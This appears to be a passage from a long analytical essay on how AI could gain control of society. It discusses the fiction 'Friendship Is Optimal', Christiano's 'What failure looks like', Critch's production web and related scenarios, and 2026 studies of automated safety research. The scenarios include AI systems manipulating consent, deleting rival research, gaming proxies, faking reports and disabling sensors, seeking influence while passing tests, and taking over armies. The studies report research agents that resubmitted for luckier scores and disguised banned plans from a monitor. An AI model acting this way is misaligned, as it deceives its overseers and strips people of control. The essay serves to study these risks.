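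Customers saw smaller signs. In Chatoyance's sequel, the game pronounces Síofra's name correctly straight away, with no hint of how it knows. One reader, Speven Dillberg, found this unnerving, but another, Listic, replied that players willingly accept whatever happens when they start a new game. The game also tells Síofra to go to bed, much as the earring advised its wearers about bedtime.

Players could have learned more by comparing notes. Commenting on the same sequel, Iceman accepted the criticism that CelestAI should have talked differently to different characters in the original novella, since "of course she would". If CelestAI gives each person the reasons most likely to move them, two friends who discussed its pitch might notice that it had given them different reasons. Kadmi Rachumion learned about the earring in a similar way, by looking at many wearers instead of one.

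People might also have been more suspicious if CelestAI had ordered them to upload. In another comment, Iceman wrote that many people value not being controlled and instinctively sense that "It's for your own good" is almost never true. CelestAI largely avoids this resistance by asking for permission.

Individuals can refuse to upload for as long as they live. CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth, and he dies a human. But refusal stops being a way for humanity to keep control much earlier. CelestAI hacks every website it can find that holds a copy of Hanna's research and deletes the files. It also persuades as many programmers with the relevant knowledge as it can to emigrate. This protects people from hostile AIs, but it also removes those best able to build a rival or understand what CelestAI is doing. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" push their opponents out of influential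 jobs, whereas these programmers leave the world voluntarily.

Two other sequels are set at either end of this period. "Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit" (Skyros, 2015) follows Ryan Szilard, an outsider who worries that Hofvarpnir is developing a general AI. "Always Say No", by Defoloce, takes place after most people have emigrated. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal*, civilisation has all but collapsed, and CelestAI recruits Greg, a former soldier, to reach people who are now willing to upload. Their consent still counts under the rule, although they have very few alternatives left.

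### Beings that CelestAI never asks

CelestAI needs consent only from humans, as its program defines "human". When it meets an alien species that fits the definition, though most people wouldn't call it human, it decides to bring the aliens into the game. It destroys the species that don't fit and turns their planets into hardware. It treats the remaining life on Earth the same way once the last human has died.

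A stricter consent rule would not help these species. Hanna wrote CelestAI's limits for a game on Earth and didn't consider what the AI might do elsewhere in the universe. Hasbro, the players and the emigrants had no right to agree to this on anyone else's behalf, and most of them didn't know they were doing so.

The ponies that CelestAI creates to keep emigrants company are a less obvious case. *Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay about the different outcomes people call AI doom, regards them as full people, as morally important as the emigrants. But they exist to be ideal companions for somebody else. Butterscotch may well be happy with David, but CelestAI designed her to suit him and rewrote her memories, without asking her as far as the plot guide shows.

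### Utopia or horror

In *MLP*, a review of the cartoon, the essayist Gwern reports an impressively even split between readers who saw the story as a utopia and readers who saw it as a particularly horrifying dystopia. According to Gwern, the typical reaction is that the story's world would be hell but still better than ours.

In a mock-solemn LessWrong comment, Iceman argued that CelestAI was more likely to be created than Clippy, the standard imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, partly because more people would try to build CelestAI. A user called jbash replied, "I could live with CelestAI", and doubted that the most likely real outcome would be as good.

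The two sides disagree partly because one looks at how the emigrants are doing, which is healthy, ageless and mostly enjoying themselves, while the other looks at how they got there, as in the case of Lars and his beer. The destroyed alien civilisations ought to trouble both sides, but they appear late in the story and nobody the reader cares about lives there.

*Varieties of Doom* uses the story to make two points, the first about living alongside something that is better than you at everything. CelestAI could satisfy people's need for company by itself, but most people would resent watching it outdo them all day. So it gives each emigrant a circle of friends, and they gradually forget that CelestAI is behind everything around them. According to the essay, this would probably work. On this reading, the games help distract people from having lost any future that doesn't depend on CelestAI's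 care.

The essay also places "Friendship Is Optimal" among writings that taught a generation of AI-risk thinkers to expect either heaven or hell, with nothing stable in between. It argues that the story, though nominally horror, mainly made readers want pony heaven.

The story may also have drawn people to AI safety. *noosphere89's shortform* repeats the claim that many of those worried about AI doom came to the subject through this story and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, another work of fan fiction. noosphere89 adds that much writing about AI doom resembles good fan fiction. If so, some readers may have based their sense of what is likely on a vivid plot, which is the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland.

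### Whether the story needs this kind of AI

Iceman came to think that the story had got AI wrong, and wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (November 2023), "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" CelestAI comes from an older theory in which an advanced AI has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and works out the plan that scores highest. Iceman pointed out that neither the Go-playing program AlphaGo nor the GPT language models had a utility function in that sense. Developers also hadn't given an AI a goal like CelestAI's and seen it conclude that it should keep improving itself. Iceman didn't consider any of these systems agents, not even AutoGPT, a program that let a language model set its own tasks.

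*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* makes a similar complaint about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential book on AI risk. It argues that much of the concern about AI came from one very specific model of how advanced AI would work, and that this model has received very little support since large language models appeared.

Part of Iceman's statement is out of date. By late 2026, AI models routinely work as agents, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Iceman had also written on LessWrong that deep-learning systems didn't seem likely to improve themselves explosively. The user jimrandomh replied that nobody should expect this before AI could develop its own software without close help from a skilled programmer. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the lack of explosive self-improvement in 2023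 was weak evidence that it wouldn't happen later. But Iceman's main point still holds. Developers shape today's models by training them on text and feedback, and nobody writes a formula like CelestAI's into them.

*Varieties of Doom* calls the retraction premature. The best reply to Iceman is probably that different parts of the plot need different kinds of AI.

| Event in the story | What it requires of the AI |
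|---|---|
| David hears the argument most likely to move him | Skill at persuasion and knowledge of the customer |
| A yes from a drunk or a child counts | Nothing special, because the fault is in the rule |
| Staying gets worse as others leave | An offer that enough people want |
| Lars has a bad month so that he will ask for a change | Planning weeks ahead and predicting one person closely |
| Rival research disappears and its programmers emigrate | A lasting interest in protecting its own position |
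| Galaxies become hardware | A goal that no amount of success satisfies |

Only the last row clearly requires something like a utility maximiser, and the row above it requires at least a persistent goal. The first three rows could happen with an ordinary commercial product, except for the uploading, which nobody can do. Experiments have already found AI persuasive in conversation.

The seller's AI wouldn't need a goal of its own to end up misleading people. Suppose a company tries two sales scripts on 1,000 people each. The first explains plainly that the procedure destroys the body, and 40 people agree. The second mentions this only in its final line, and 60 agree. The company keeps the second script and tests it against a new one. Ten more rounds, each raising the agreement rate by a tenth, would take it from 6% to nearly 16%. The scripts would get better at getting people to agree even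 if neither the company's staff nor its AI intended to mislead anyone.

However, the reply works for only part of the story. An ordinary company must deal with competitors, journalists and courts, and some customers would know from the news that the procedure destroys the body. CelestAI faces little of this because it gets rid of its rivals and outthinks everyone else, which requires the abilities in the lower half of the table. Without those abilities, many people might still lose their lives on Earth because of a bad consent rule, but a large population would probably remain to change the rule.

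A language model trained on human writing would also have learned that a drunk person's agreement isn't proper consent, but this helps only if training has made the model act on it. CelestAI understood Lars's complaint about coercion and still answered with the definition in its program.

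## Handing over what can be measured: "What failure looks like"

The company that tested sales scripts for uploading counted how many customers agreed, but didn't find out whether they understood the offer, because understanding is harder to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how a whole society could lose control through choices like this, even with no CelestAI and nobody planning it.

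The essay illustrates two types of failure without characters or dates, and Christiano warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. In Part I, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and human intentions gradually stop shaping society. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence for themselves, and the slow decline ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano thinks these are the most important problems if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want.

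### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try a hundred messages on voters like Bob and send him the one that works best. Trial and error works for any goal they can measure quickly. Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use for this, because they won't see the results for years and people will disagree about how to score them. To help Bob, they would have to understand what they were doing and why it should turn out well.

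Christiano gives several such pairs. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping someone live a good life. In each pair, the measurable goal is a proxy for the other. Companies and police forces pursued proxies long before AI. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search through a vast number of strategies for improving any score, but it helps much less with goals that have no score.

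Today's language models weaken this argument somewhat. They can explain Alice's policies to Bob, and they learned to do so largely from human writing rather than by experimenting on voters. But training on people's ratings also rewards explanations Bob likes, whether or not they help him decide well.

### A police force that lowers reported crime

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement, which he covers in a couple of sentences. The details and numbers below are invented to show how it could happen.

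A city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 600 of them. The city buys an AI system to plan patrols and handle complaints, and judges it by the number of reported burglaries. Preventing 100 burglaries would cut reports by 60. If the system instead made the report form longer, and victims then reported only half of all burglaries, reports would fall by 100 at almost no cost. A system that tries many changes and keeps whatever lowers the number will probably find the longer form soon. As with the sales scripts, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

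Somebody notices that insurance claims haven't fallen, so the city brings back the short form and adds a yearly survey of how safe residents feel. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, as people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. But the survey is another proxy, and the system can improve the answers by keeping burglaries out of the news. In Christiano's version, law enforcement ends up creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

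Each repair also depends on someone working out what the system is doing. A clerk can compare two report forms, but once the system is adjusting patrols, letters and press briefings every hour, no official can tell which changes prevent crime and which only improve the figures. So the city buys another AI to audit the police system and design better measures. The city then needs a way to judge the auditor too, perhaps by how satisfied councillors are with its reports.

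By this point, human reasoning can no longer compete. The councillors still debate what kind of policing they want, but the outcome depends mostly on what the systems are scored on. Christiano adds that millions of other systems, pursuing simple goals of their own, would eventually resist large attempts at reform. In this city, those might include the system that runs the mayor's re-election campaign.

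Searching harder for high scores doesn't automatically make residents worse off, though. Suppose a strategy's score is its real effect on crime plus a misleading effect on the figures, and the two effects are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the top-scoring strategy out of 1,000 will have about twice the real effect and twice the misleading effect of the top-scoring strategy out of ten. Residents would be safer, but they would overestimate their safety by more. For Part I to end badly, misleading people must become easier than helping them, as it did with the form. This is more likely in policing or politics than in bridge building, where anyone can see whether a bridge has collapsed.

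### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, Christiano considers AI systems that tend to expand their own influence, as corrupt officials and growth-obsessed companies do. Training tries a huge number of variations and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system that understood its situation would also score well, because developers give more work to systems with good scores. Developers couldn't use scores alone to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

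Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common because many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they could seek influence competently. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

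Tests for good behaviour can raise the proportion of AI systems that seek influence. In an example with invented numbers, developers start with 90 straightforward systems and 10 influence-seekers, and run ten rounds of tests, removing the systems that fail. In each round, 20% of the remaining straightforward systems fail because they make honest mistakes, while only 5% of the influence-seekers fail because they take great care to look good. After ten rounds, about 10 straightforward systems and 6 influence-seekers remain, so the proportion of influence-seekers has risen from 10% to 38%. This depends on the influence-seekers being better at passing the tests. If the testers can detect the influence-seekers, the same ten rounds will remove them.

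Christiano therefore thinks that defenders must understand the situation better than the systems they guard against. As those systems become too complex for humans to understand, the defenders will have to be AI systems too, and training could also produce influence-seekers among them.

He returned to this in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Suppose an AI misbehaves by disabling a server, and a person notices and gives it a low reward. The AI could learn not to misbehave, or it could learn to make sure nobody notices next time. Both would avoid the low reward, and Christiano says it is very unclear which lesson training would produce. He also expected that, if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably come before any disaster.

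### A failure that nobody can repair

Early on, the influence-seeking systems in Part II gain influence by being useful. They make money for their owners, give governments sensible advice and try to make people happy. They have good reason to keep this up as long as people can still replace a system that misbehaves.

This changes once society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seekers then have more to gain from controlling what comes after such a failure than from behaving well. Society would probably reach that point during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock, and their failures make conditions less familiar for the others, which start to fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. The survivors, unlike those of an ordinary disaster, face powerful systems that they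 probably can't get rid of.

Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster. Police forces, ministries and armies gradually automate, until one day a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. The leader tries to respond, but has to rely on the same automated institutions to do it.

### Who agrees, and to what

Nearly everything in Part I is voluntary. Customers buy from the companies that serve them best by the usual measures. Investors hire advisers whose clients do well, and the advisers eventually manipulate the investors into believing their money is changing the world. Voters support laws that seem to address real problems. In the invented city, the council chooses the patrol system and could choose another.

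People agree to the measured result, such as fewer reported burglaries, but nobody asks them to approve the methods. If the police lower that number by suppressing complaints, the citizens who complained haven't agreed to it. People's consent also becomes less informed over time, because AI systems increasingly shape the information they would need to object.

In Part II, people agree to use the systems and to give more work to those that seem trustworthy, but they don't agree to the final breakdown. The systems therefore gain control by agreement up to the shock, and by force or disobedience after it. In "Friendship Is Optimal", CelestAI needs each person to say yes right up to the end, whereas Christiano's systems need people's cooperation only until people can no longer do without them.

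### What people would notice

The warning signs in Part I are real but vague. Many ordinary people feel that something has gone wrong, and populist movements demand reform without knowing exactly what to change. Experts disagree about whether things are getting better or worse. People do get richer for a while, and the trouble looks much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. It is also debatable whether the AI systems' goals are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano doubts there would ever be a moment when everyone recognised that things had gone badly wrong.

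Some countries do slow their adoption of AI, but they soon fall behind economically and militarily. Their example discourages others, particularly because AI systems elsewhere are optimized to make the countries that use them look prosperous.

Part II describes more dramatic signs. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a police system might seize resources to stop anyone from shutting it down. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger by then but to disagree about its size, and a remedy could be very expensive. They might wait for a clear warning before acting and never get one. If they promptly fix each small failure, the next one they see could be too large to recover from.

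This last worry might be too pessimistic, since aviation authorities learn a great deal from small failures without waiting for a medium-sized disaster. But they can inspect the wreckage, and they don't have to wonder whether other aircraft are deliberately hiding the same fault, as an influence-seeking AI might.

### Whether the story ends with an army

Christiano begins by rejecting the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, objected in a comment on the essay that this could easily mislead readers into thinking the scenarios involve no armed force. He argued that they still end with AIs controlling military force, because by then any effective army would be automated. A summary in Vox had missed this point.

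Shulman's point fits Christiano's scene of the military order that nobody carries out. It also affects how reversible Part I is, because even if the public understood what had happened and united to change it, the AIs would control the weapons. People might live contentedly for decades without finding this out, since the AIs would have no need to use force against a population that wasn't resisting.

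### What would make Part I permanent

Part I is less clear than Part II about why people couldn't change course. A city can, for example, cancel its contract for police software. Sam Clarke spent about 70 hours trying to make this kind of scenario more precise, including what would make it irreversible, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020).

The essay contains several possible answers. Uncertainty about whether things are going badly would delay a response, but more evidence could resolve it. Competition would stop one country from acting alone, but rival countries could in principle agree to act together. People might also have lost the skills to run things themselves, as in the hospital that depends on its scheduling program. Relearning those skills would be slow and expensive, but a society that had twenty years to do it probably could.

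None of these obstacles looks permanent by itself, but together they are much worse, because a treaty is hard to negotiate while experts disagree about whether there is a problem, and people lose more skills with each year of delay. The most lasting obstacles are probably the military force that Shulman pointed out and persuasion good enough to stop people from wanting a change. Without these two, Part I might describe a bad century that people could eventually correct.

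### AI agents on problems with a score

AI companies are starting to hand over some of their own safety research to AI, which offers a small test of Christiano's distinction. If he is right, AI should become good at safety problems with a score before the rest. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate these "number-go-up" tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust, since anyone can check the result. Humans still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

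Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour.

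The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, measuring the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70%, for example, would have closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together, so a method scored zero overall if there was a single benchmark it didn't improve.

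According to an earlier version of the paper, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on an extra benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. That comparison favors the AI, because the agents could learn from their results and submit the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they did.

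These results support Christiano's claim that AI is good at pursuing measurable goals. They also count against a crude version of his worry, because raising the scores mostly improved behaviour more widely. But the researchers had been careful with the proxies. They used several benchmarks for each problem, kept one hidden and had another AI check the agents' code. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

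Agents still sometimes pursued higher scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. Chen and colleagues report that their monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewing it. No cheating attempt became one of the reported methods, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

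A less obvious gap was in the check meant to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities. It rejected a method only if the damage was clearly larger than statistical noise, which for following instructions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, and on five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops on all ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though the tests aren't independent, since they used the same 200 prompts and some of the same models. The agents had no incentive to avoid harm too small for the check to catch, just as the city's system had no incentive to keep the form short.

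The researchers also tried using one AI to train a more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This task is closer to what a lab might hand over, but it makes the quality of the audit much more important.

### Judging research that has no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. For each pair, the models had to pick the proposal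 that researcher preferred.

Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing would get 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it could score ten points higher or lower. Fable 5 was therefore only just better than chance, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance.

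The human figure is weaker than it looks. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, according to Baig and colleagues. Discussion and high confidence raised this to 68%, and choosing pairs with large differences in score raised it to 77%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the models hadn't had enough time or information either. Also, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

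One of the models' mistakes is very close to what Christiano describes. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, which is much easier to judge than whether the work is worth doing. They did this even though the instructions said not to focus on it. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

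In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results show no sign of the rapid progress that AI has made elsewhere, though there were too few pairs to show that judgment is getting worse. The same month, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer can check that proof line by line. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect AI to change society more gradually, also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

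*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern in other research fields. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the scientific literature up to 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Christiano's argument would predict this gap if training rewards whatever a reader can judge quickly. However, the experts were only estimating success, and may have favoured ideas that resembled work already under way.

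Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra are some evidence against Part I. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Customers noticed the difference, and most of their feedback was negative. Such complaints are how people are supposed to correct a bad proxy, and Christiano expects these corrections to work at first.

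These tests can't show whether the gap between measurable and unmeasurable tasks will last. The difference in results may come partly from the set-up, because the agents working on the ten problems could try an idea, see a score and try again, while the models in TASTE had to judge proposals without that feedback. Better training might also close the gap, and AI could then help people with the judgments that Christiano fears they will lose. Neither study lasted long enough or involved enough people to test what happens when a whole society relies on proxies for decades.

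Part I also depends on whether people can follow what AI is doing, and the early signs are discouraging. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of dense jargon. Researchers who read them often got a biased or incorrect idea of what had happened.

### Christiano in November 2026

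Forbes Australia reported that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *AI #194*, Zvi quotes him as seeing a "material risk" of one within 6 to 12 months. Neither quote includes a probability, and a risk well below 50% can still be worth acting on.

The cause he described is much the same as in 2019. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. But three years is very little time for the slow scenario in Part I, which requires AI to spread through companies, police forces and governments, people to grow richer and argue about whether anything is wrong, and reforms to fail.

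Christiano wrote in the 2019 essay that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the usual picture of a sudden AI catastrophe. The basic problems would be the same, but they would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. His recent warning doesn't contradict the essay, but it makes the slow version seem less likely.

It also changes who agrees. In the slow version, customers, voters and governments accept offers, and many have some chance to complain, whereas in the fast version the people who agree may be a few hundred employees of one company. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research behind the safety case for each new generation of AI. Humans hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks. The paper argues that this could persuade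 researchers that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. If so, the employees could make the decision in good faith, without anyone outside the company having had a chance to refuse.

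## Companies and offices run by AI: the "production web" and its relatives

In two stories from 2021, people lose control to AI through decisions that feel more like buying better accounting software. Employees who hand safety research to AI, by contrast, know that they are making an important decision. Both stories illustrate a mechanism, and neither author offers a forecast.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells the first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Several tech companies start selling "management assistants", programs that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle some staff conflicts.

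Companies that keep making decisions the slow way fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes up to the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively, which makes them attractive partners for one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another. Together with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant, which upgrades the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all remaining workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

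Banks are now too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. This saves time, but it also removes the payment records that auditors relied on. The companies keep selling people plenty of goods at very low prices. Critch loosely describes their goal as maximising production, but they actually pursue whatever their early training on productive business practices happened to instil.

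Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

### Why one refusal changes little

Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who leads. He calls processes like this "robust agent-agnostic processes" (RAAPs) because they reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

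Critch illustrates this by retelling the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's spending will benefit society. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. When some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

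One company can do little by refusing to automate. In a made-up market shared by ten companies of equal size, those run by AI grow by 20% a year and those run by people grow by 5%. If nine automate, the one that refuses has less than 3% of the market after ten years. If only one automates, it has 30% after ten years and 62% after twenty. Nine refusals delay the market's shift to AI-run companies by a decade or two, which is worth having, but they don't prevent it.

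The example rests on the same questionable assumption as Critch's story, that the more efficient company always wins. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and some customers would pay extra to deal with a person. A law could also bind all ten companies, just as limits on drivers' hours stop haulage firms from competing by exhausting their drivers. Such a law is much harder to get when the companies are in different countries and each government wants the growth.

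In Critch's fastest version, lawmakers have very little time to act. Automated organisations that broker business deals spread within months. One builds free solar-powered houses and gives many homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the organisations appear to be doing good.

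### A world without bad news

Christiano published the second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), shortly after Critch's. "Outer" refers to what training rewards. The AIs in this story learn to make things look good to people, because their training rewarded that, and they have no hidden goals. Christiano considers this one of the less realistic parts of the story.

AI starts by running factories, warehouses and shipping. Investors fear missing out, and American defence officials fear that China's boom will outpace their country's. At first the people involved understand what is happening. Later they can't tell why one robot design is better than another or whether an investment is sound, so they judge by results. Their account balances go up, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed.

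Some of these results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results without the revenue to support them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that all seems well.

People respond sensibly, penalising an AI whenever a fraud comes to light later and adding satellites, cameras, auditors, and more auditors to check other auditors. These measures work for years because the AIs learn to avoid anything that might later look suspicious. When drones become able to commit crimes that nobody can trace to an owner, people add rules and surveillance that make the crimes traceable again. Cities are safe, although no human really understands how the rules work.

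This society is more competent than most of the others in these stories. Its mistake is hard to see because, for a long time, the easiest way for an AI to prevent reports of trouble is to prevent the trouble. But other AIs build and maintain the cameras, communications and auditors, and eventually the machines can control the reports directly. They then disable the sensors, feed the system good news permanently, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

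People also train AI watchdogs to raise alarms, and at first these lead to real improvements. Later, people can no longer tell real threats from bogus ones. AI auditors trained to be sceptical always find a problem, but can't explain it in terms people understand, while the other auditors never find one. If one factory in 100 is secretly making weapons, and an auditor raises the alarm about all 100, the chance that any particular factory is making them is still 1%.

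Opting out alone is no easier here than in the production web. A client who dismisses the AI adviser probably earns less, and a city without automated defences is open to theft, kidnapping and extortion by drones. For a while, a country could still shut everything down and let experts find out what the factories are doing. But its own AI systems credibly forecast that it would become militarily irrelevant if China didn't do the same.

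The table compares what four people would see in the two stories before it was too late.

| | Production web | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Software that does most of the job, then a generous retirement package | AI-written talking points about decisions the manager can't follow |
| Shareholder | Fast growth, and a board that can't tell whether the company serves people or merely appeases them | A rising balance, after a few frauds that people caught and corrected |
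| Regulator | Booming output, missing payment records and no obvious harm to consumers | Rules that work by every available measure but that nobody understands |
| Voter | Very cheap goods, and in one version richer neighbours with looser rules | New homes, better health and frightening warnings that never seem to come true |

The regulator in the production web also has a legal problem because, as Critch points out, antitrust policy uses a consumer welfare standard. That makes it hard to bring a case against a company that sells people good products at low prices. The board perhaps gets the clearest warning, since directors who can't say what their company is doing have a good reason to slow it down, but in both stories slowing down is already expensive by then.

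Christiano doesn't give the story a probability. The story assumes that AI is harder to align, society copes better and the outcome is still worse than he expected. He put each of these at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. The change in the story takes about three years, while he guessed it would take somewhere between 3 and 30. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

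### Whether faithful AIs would be enough

Both stories combine fierce competition with AIs that don't quite do what people want. Critch and Christiano debated at length in 2021 which of these matters more.

Critch asked readers to imagine an automated chief executive that follows its board's instructions. At first the board meets with the AI regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals have dropped theirs, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody arranges an agreement to stop. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could reach such agreements.

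Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned. Alignment research is meant to prevent an AI from keeping its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want. An aligned AI could run the company just as fast and would still tell the board where things were heading. He also didn't see why the shareholders would end up with nothing if every AI was trying to benefit them.

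The dispute is partly about how much it costs a company to care about people. Competition might force everyone to reinvest nearly all their profits, leaving little for human needs. Christiano thought this pressure was very weak. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their returns and one reinvests only 95%, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The simplest growth model gives a fall of about a third, because the owner's wealth would grow about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)). Either way, the owner would be thousands of times richer than before and could easily afford food and clean air.

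Carl Shulman, who had stressed the role of armies in Christiano's earlier story, took Christiano's side here too. A handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If honest AI advisers told the leaders of these governments that the race was about to kill them and everyone else, the leaders would have both the motive and the means to stop it. He thought most of the risk would be removed if AIs were reasonably faithful to their individual users.

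Critch answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that each small loss might be too subtle to make leaders call a meeting. A faction that cares only about efficiency could grow within one country, make that country stronger and push rival countries to copy it. In 2021, Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power.

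Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about how the story ends. An AI that lets its owners run out of oxygen is not faithful in any useful sense, even if it followed every instruction. Critch is more convincing about how companies reach that point, because competition affects how much unfaithfulness a board will tolerate. Critch also accepted that the story would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either problem.

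### When institutions no longer need people's work

A company's AI could serve its shareholders perfectly and do nothing for people who own no shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these people have had some protection because the economy and the state need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments depend on taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to listen to citizens. Votes, strikes and boycotts matter too, but a strike achieves little once the employer has a cheaper replacement for the workers.

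If AI does nearly all work better than people do, companies and states can prosper without most people, who can then lose influence even if no AI plots against them. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, since a company that has replaced its staff has the money and motive to lobby for laws that let it replace more. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might grow richer for a time while making fewer of the decisions. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

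But people can have power without working. Pensioners live on savings and tax-funded pensions, and politicians are careful not to anger them. If AIs reliably did what people asked, citizens could own much of the AI economy, tax the rest, and have their own AIs warn them when they were losing influence. This is a strong argument, and it applies Christiano and Shulman's reply to Critch to a whole society.

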